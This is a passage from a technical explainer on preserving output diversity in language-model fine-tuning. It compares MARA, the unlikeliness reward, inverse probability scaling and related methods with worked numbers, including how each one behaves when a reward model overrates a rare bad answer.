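Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), takes a good answer with a high reference probability as its anchor and raises the reward of the other good answers by the amount this formula gives. If the reference probabilities are 40% for a and 10% for b, and β is 0.1, the bonus for b is 0.14. Answers that aren't good enough keep their original reward. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language tasks with and without a checkable answer, and on a model that designs molecules. They report more diverse outputs with no loss of quality.

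MARA's formula equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, so a kind of answer with fewer acceptable wordings still gets less probability in total. If a common argument has 1,000 acceptable wordings and a rare one has 10, the rare argument gets about 1% of the probability. MARA also changes only the target distribution, and training still has to get close to it.

The unlikeliness reward, which He and colleagues designed for formal proofs, works on the updates themselves. It ranks the G proofs in a group from most to least likely, starting at 0, and pays each one

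r = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G)

where R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one. Here is a group of four in which the third proof is wrong:

| Rank | Correct? | Reward | Advantage in ordinary GRPO | Advantage with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (likeliest) | yes | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 1 | yes | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 2 | no | 0 | −1.73 | −1.70 |
| 3 | yes | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

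Training now pushes toward the rarest correct proof two and a half times as strongly as toward the likeliest one. In a larger group, it can even make some correct proofs less likely. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the least likely one is wrong, the 12 likeliest proofs receive less than the group's average reward, so training lowers their probability. This may be why the method slightly lowered accuracy with one or two attempts.

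With many attempts, the unlikeliness reward did clearly better than ordinary GRPO. During training, the model solved 8,023 of 9,600 problems, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO. Some of that gain comes from a KL penalty five times as strong, which these runs also used. He et al. found that the stronger penalty alone helped prevent losses at many attempts but didn't produce a substantial gain. With the stronger penalty and two gradient steps per batch, the model solved 8,008 problems without the unlikeliness reward and 8,065 with it. The extra steps make training considerably slower.

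Sinha and colleagues, who traced mode collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward, propose inverse probability scaling. It divides each answer's reward by the probability of its outcome. For gradual training without a KL penalty, the logit of outcome i then changes at the rate

r_i − p_i Σ_j r_j

which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the earlier example of a common correct solution at 40% and a rare one at 10%, the ordinary pushes were 0.20 and 0.05. With the scaling they are 0.20 and 0.80, and training ends with the two at 50% each.

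This scaling adds noise, because a solution with a probability of 1% would earn 100 times the normal reward when it appeared, and the trainer usually has to estimate that probability from a small sample. Like the other changes to the reward, the scaling doesn't help an answer that training never samples.

### When the reward is wrong about a rare answer

Suppose a reference model gives a common good answer 60% of the time, a rare good answer 2%, a rare bad answer 2%, and other wrong answers 36%. An accurate reward is 1 for the good answers and 0 for the rest. A faulty reward also gives 1 to the rare bad answer. The table shows the optimum for each method with β = 0.1. Soft preference learning uses w = 0.2. Preference matching uses a threshold of 10% and, as in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, divides the rewards by β.

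| Method | Rare good answer, accurate reward | Rare good answer, faulty reward | Rare bad answer, faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 3.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Preference matching | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Soft preference learning | 15% | 13% | 13% |
| MARA | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 50% | 33% | 33% |

When the reward is accurate, the bad answer makes up about 0.1% of replies or less under every method. The faulty reward gives it the same score as the rare good answer, and the two have the same reference probability, so their shares rise by the same amount. MARA, which raises the rare good answer's share the most, also raises the bad answer's share from 3% of replies to 33%.

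A larger error in the reward reverses the comparison. If the bad answer scores 1.5, ordinary RLHF gives it 83% of replies and soft preference learning gives it 65%. MARA still gives it a third, because it aims to give every answer that counts as good an equal share. Compared with ordinary RLHF, spreading probability therefore makes a slightly overrated answer more common but limits how often a greatly overrated one appears.

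The other methods have the same weakness. Diverse Preference Optimization would select the bad answer as the chosen response if it were the rarest of the high-scoring answers. The unlikeliness reward would give a false proof that the checker wrongly accepted the same advantage, 0.85, as a true one. In SFT, the problem comes from errors in the examples. If a rare good form and a mistake each make up 2% of the data, GEM with T = 0.7 raises both to about 6%.

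These methods are safest where a reliable program checks the outputs. A rare proof that passes Lean's checks is almost certainly sound. A reward model trained on human ratings has few unusual answers in its training data, so its scores for them are probably among its least reliable.

### What a developer has to decide first

These methods go by probability and don't identify which rare forms should survive. They treat "Howdy", a coordinate proof and an invented name alike, as unlikely text. A developer who wants a particular dialect or view to appear has to specify it in the data, as Kou and colleagues did with their calibrated accommodation pairs, or in an explicit target, as Dierking and colleagues did with stance-distribution matching.

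The methods also differ in how often they make a form appear. If raters like the four greetings equally, MARA uses "Howdy" in 25% of replies, ordinary RLHF in 2%, and soft preference learning with w = 0.2 in about 8%. If only 2% of the shop's customers want to hear "Howdy", MARA, which produces the most variety, uses it about 12 times too often. For proofs, the exact share hardly matters as long as each useful approach appears within the number of attempts a user can make.

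Only some prompts need varied answers, but an entropy bonus applies equally to a request for a country's capital and a request for a poem. Verbalized sampling avoids this problem because users can ask for several answers only when several would help. During training, the developer has to either sort the prompts or use the model's uncertainty to sort them, as SED-SFT does.

A developer who can answer all of this may not need a special loss for SFT. Cross-entropy training already moves the model toward the proportions in its data, so if "Howdy" should open 5% of replies to casual messages and none to complaints, the most direct method is to collect examples with those proportions. Preference training can still undo the result, and at that stage the developer has to build the target proportions into the preference pairs or the reward.
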